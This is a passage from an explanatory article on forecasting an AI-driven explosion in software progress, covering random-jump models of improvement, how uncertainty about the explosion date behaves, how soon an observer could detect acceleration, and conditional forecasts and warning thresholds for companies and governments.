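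He also suspects that Anthropic's researchers had more computing power for experiments, which would explain some of the speed-up. If AI caused half of the doubling instead of 80 percent, it would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.4, and many more of the simulated runs would have survived.

Even so, the model could be checked in a way that a single trend line could not. It gave a probability to an intermediate result, and when that result came as a surprise within three months, the authors could look for the assumption responsible. Merely extending METR's horizons to 2030 would have given no prediction about research speed to check. The model can't calculate the chance that its own structure is wrong, so the authors still guess that, along with the meaning of "automated coder" in hours or dollars and most of the inputs for research taste.

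### When improvements arrive at random

Some uncertainty would remain even if forecasters knew the inputs exactly. The feedback equation from the worked example treats progress as a smooth curve that reaches infinity after 16.6 months. Li and colleagues instead model progress as a series of separate improvements. Each makes the software better by the same percentage and arrives after a random wait, and the waits get shorter on average as the software gets better.

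The explosion date then becomes a distribution. It is wider when progress comes in a few large improvements rather than many small ones, because random variation in the waits between improvements mostly cancels out over many waits. If each improvement makes software 1 percent better, the explosion comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90 percent of cases. If each one doubles the software's quality, that range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. Randomness changes when an explosion happens, but whether one happens still depends on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

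One might hope that the date would become easier to pin down as it approached. In absolute terms it does, but the relative uncertainty stays the same. Suppose each improvement is a doubling:

| Expected time to the next doubling | Average time left | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 7.1 months |
| 1 week | 4.2 weeks | 2.1 to 7.1 weeks |

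In every row, the top of the range is 3.3 times the bottom, because the process after any improvement is a faster copy of the whole process and keeps the same proportions. This ratio applies to a forecaster who knows the equation exactly. A real forecaster would also learn about r along the way, which would remove some of the uncertainty but never this part.

Doubt about r can make the expected wait for the explosion infinite, even for a forecaster who is certain that r is above 1 and that the explosion will come. In the smooth version, the wait is inversely proportional to ε, the amount by which the growth exponent exceeds 1. The wait is 16.6 months if ε is 0.39, nearly 14 years if ε is 0.039, and almost 140 years if ε is 0.0039. The values of ε near zero can be divided into endless bands, each with values a tenth as large as the last. If those values are about equally plausible, ε is a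 tenth as likely to lie in each successive band, but the wait there is ten times as long. Every band therefore adds about the same amount to the average wait, and because the bands never end, the average is infinite.

The median wait is still an ordinary number. Li and colleagues took one of the published ranges for r, from 0.73 to 2.09, and turned it into a probability distribution, which gave a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait under full automation is 17.3 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and 7 percent of more than ten. Averaging the dates from a simulation may give a number that depends mostly on a few extreme runs, a problem forecasters avoid by giving a median and a range.

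If every improvement reaches the AI workforce only after a fixed delay, the value can't become infinite here either, just as it can't on the smooth curve. Growth can still be very fast. On the smooth curve, with a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the number of completed doublings itself eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

### How soon could anyone tell?

By Li and colleagues' formula, an ideal observer in the earlier example needed about 29 improvements of 10 percent to tell an explosion from steady growth. Smaller improvements change the answer. Suppose each makes software 5 percent better, with ε at 0.39 and a 5 percent chance of error:

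- ℓ = 0.39 × ln 1.05 = 0.0190
- (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) = 3.19
- 0.0190^(−2/3) = 14.0
- n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3) = 3.19 × 14.0, or about 45

After 45 improvements of 5 percent, software is 1.05^45, or about nine times, better. At the pace of the worked example, this takes nearly ten months on average and leaves about seven. All of this is arithmetic from a formula that is exact only in the limit of very small improvements, and it forecasts nothing about real AI. For sizes where Li and colleagues computed the exact number, the outcome varies a great deal:

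| Each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months elapsed | Months left (90 percent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| A doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

If progress comes in big jumps, even an ideal observer finds out when it is nearly over.

Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that the forecaster would need to observe about 1.6 times as many improvements if she didn't know how fast they arrived at the start. In the 5 percent example, she would need about 71. Software would then be about 32 times better, and little more than four months would remain. If the speed-up could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations would be enough, because she couldn't distinguish a tiny acceleration from none.

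Real observers can't even count improvements. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three about a day later because of a sign error. Li and colleagues note that the 722 formed 372 families of related results, and that some had no computer-checked proof. It isn't clear whether an observer should count 722 ideas, 372 or fewer.

Test scores are ambiguous too. After METR's November report, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew its chart of Anthropic's models in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. The points also fit quite well with a single jump in capability at the Mythos model family, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. A few points aren't enough to distinguish that pattern from the ever-steeper curve of an explosion.

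METR's researchers saw much more than this but couldn't publish it. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material could have helped competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's estimate without being able to repeat it, and METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access. The estimate's range of 1.3 to 3 covers both a modest speed-up and one that would transform the field.

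### Conditions and warning thresholds

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project's dates have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Its published materials had previously implied that the dates allowed for government slowdowns, but some of the authors were assuming there would be none, so their medians weren't all directly comparable. The change fits Popper's view that scientific predictions are normally conditional. However, if companies or governments do slow development down, nobody can score the forecast. The project could reduce this problem by also publishing the probability that the condition will hold.

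Conditional forecasts can also compare policies. In Li and colleagues' smooth model, companies that moved half of their automated researchers to other work, such as safety, would delay the explosion from 16.6 months to about 44 months but not prevent it. If they instead moved a larger share as software improved, reaching 47 percent when it was ten times better and 85 percent when it was a thousand times better, growth would be exponential and there would be no explosion.

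Other forecasters try to say which observations would change their minds. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, horizons were doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 but not dramatically so, and he revised his forecast. When Anthropic predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to work out what would have to happen along the way. It called the prediction unlikely to come true, gave Anthropic some credit for making it, and said it would have been better if the company had also predicted intermediate steps.

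A threshold works best if somebody fixes the measure, the level and the response before the data arrive. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company already appeared to have crossed it, although in September Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. A threshold of two can't settle such a disagreement when the uncertainty range runs from 1.3 to 3, and those who would have to act on the answer have an interest in what it is. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish such indicators, which would at least give outsiders the same figures to work from.

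Li and colleagues' 5 percent error rate applies to an observer who decides once, after a preset number of improvements. Someone who tests the data every month and raises the alarm at the first positive result will have more false alarms, so she needs a stricter test, which will take longer to detect a real break.

Because the time left shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, Li and colleagues suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. If improvements are doublings and ε is 0.39, a government that wants a 95 percent chance of finishing a twelve-month response before the explosion has to begin while the next doubling is expected to take at least 5.6 months. In the worked example, the first doubling is expected to take only 4.5 months, so even a government that began on the first day would be too late to have that chance. Work on a law that took three years,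 as the EU's AI Act did, would have to start while the next doubling was expected to take about 17 months.
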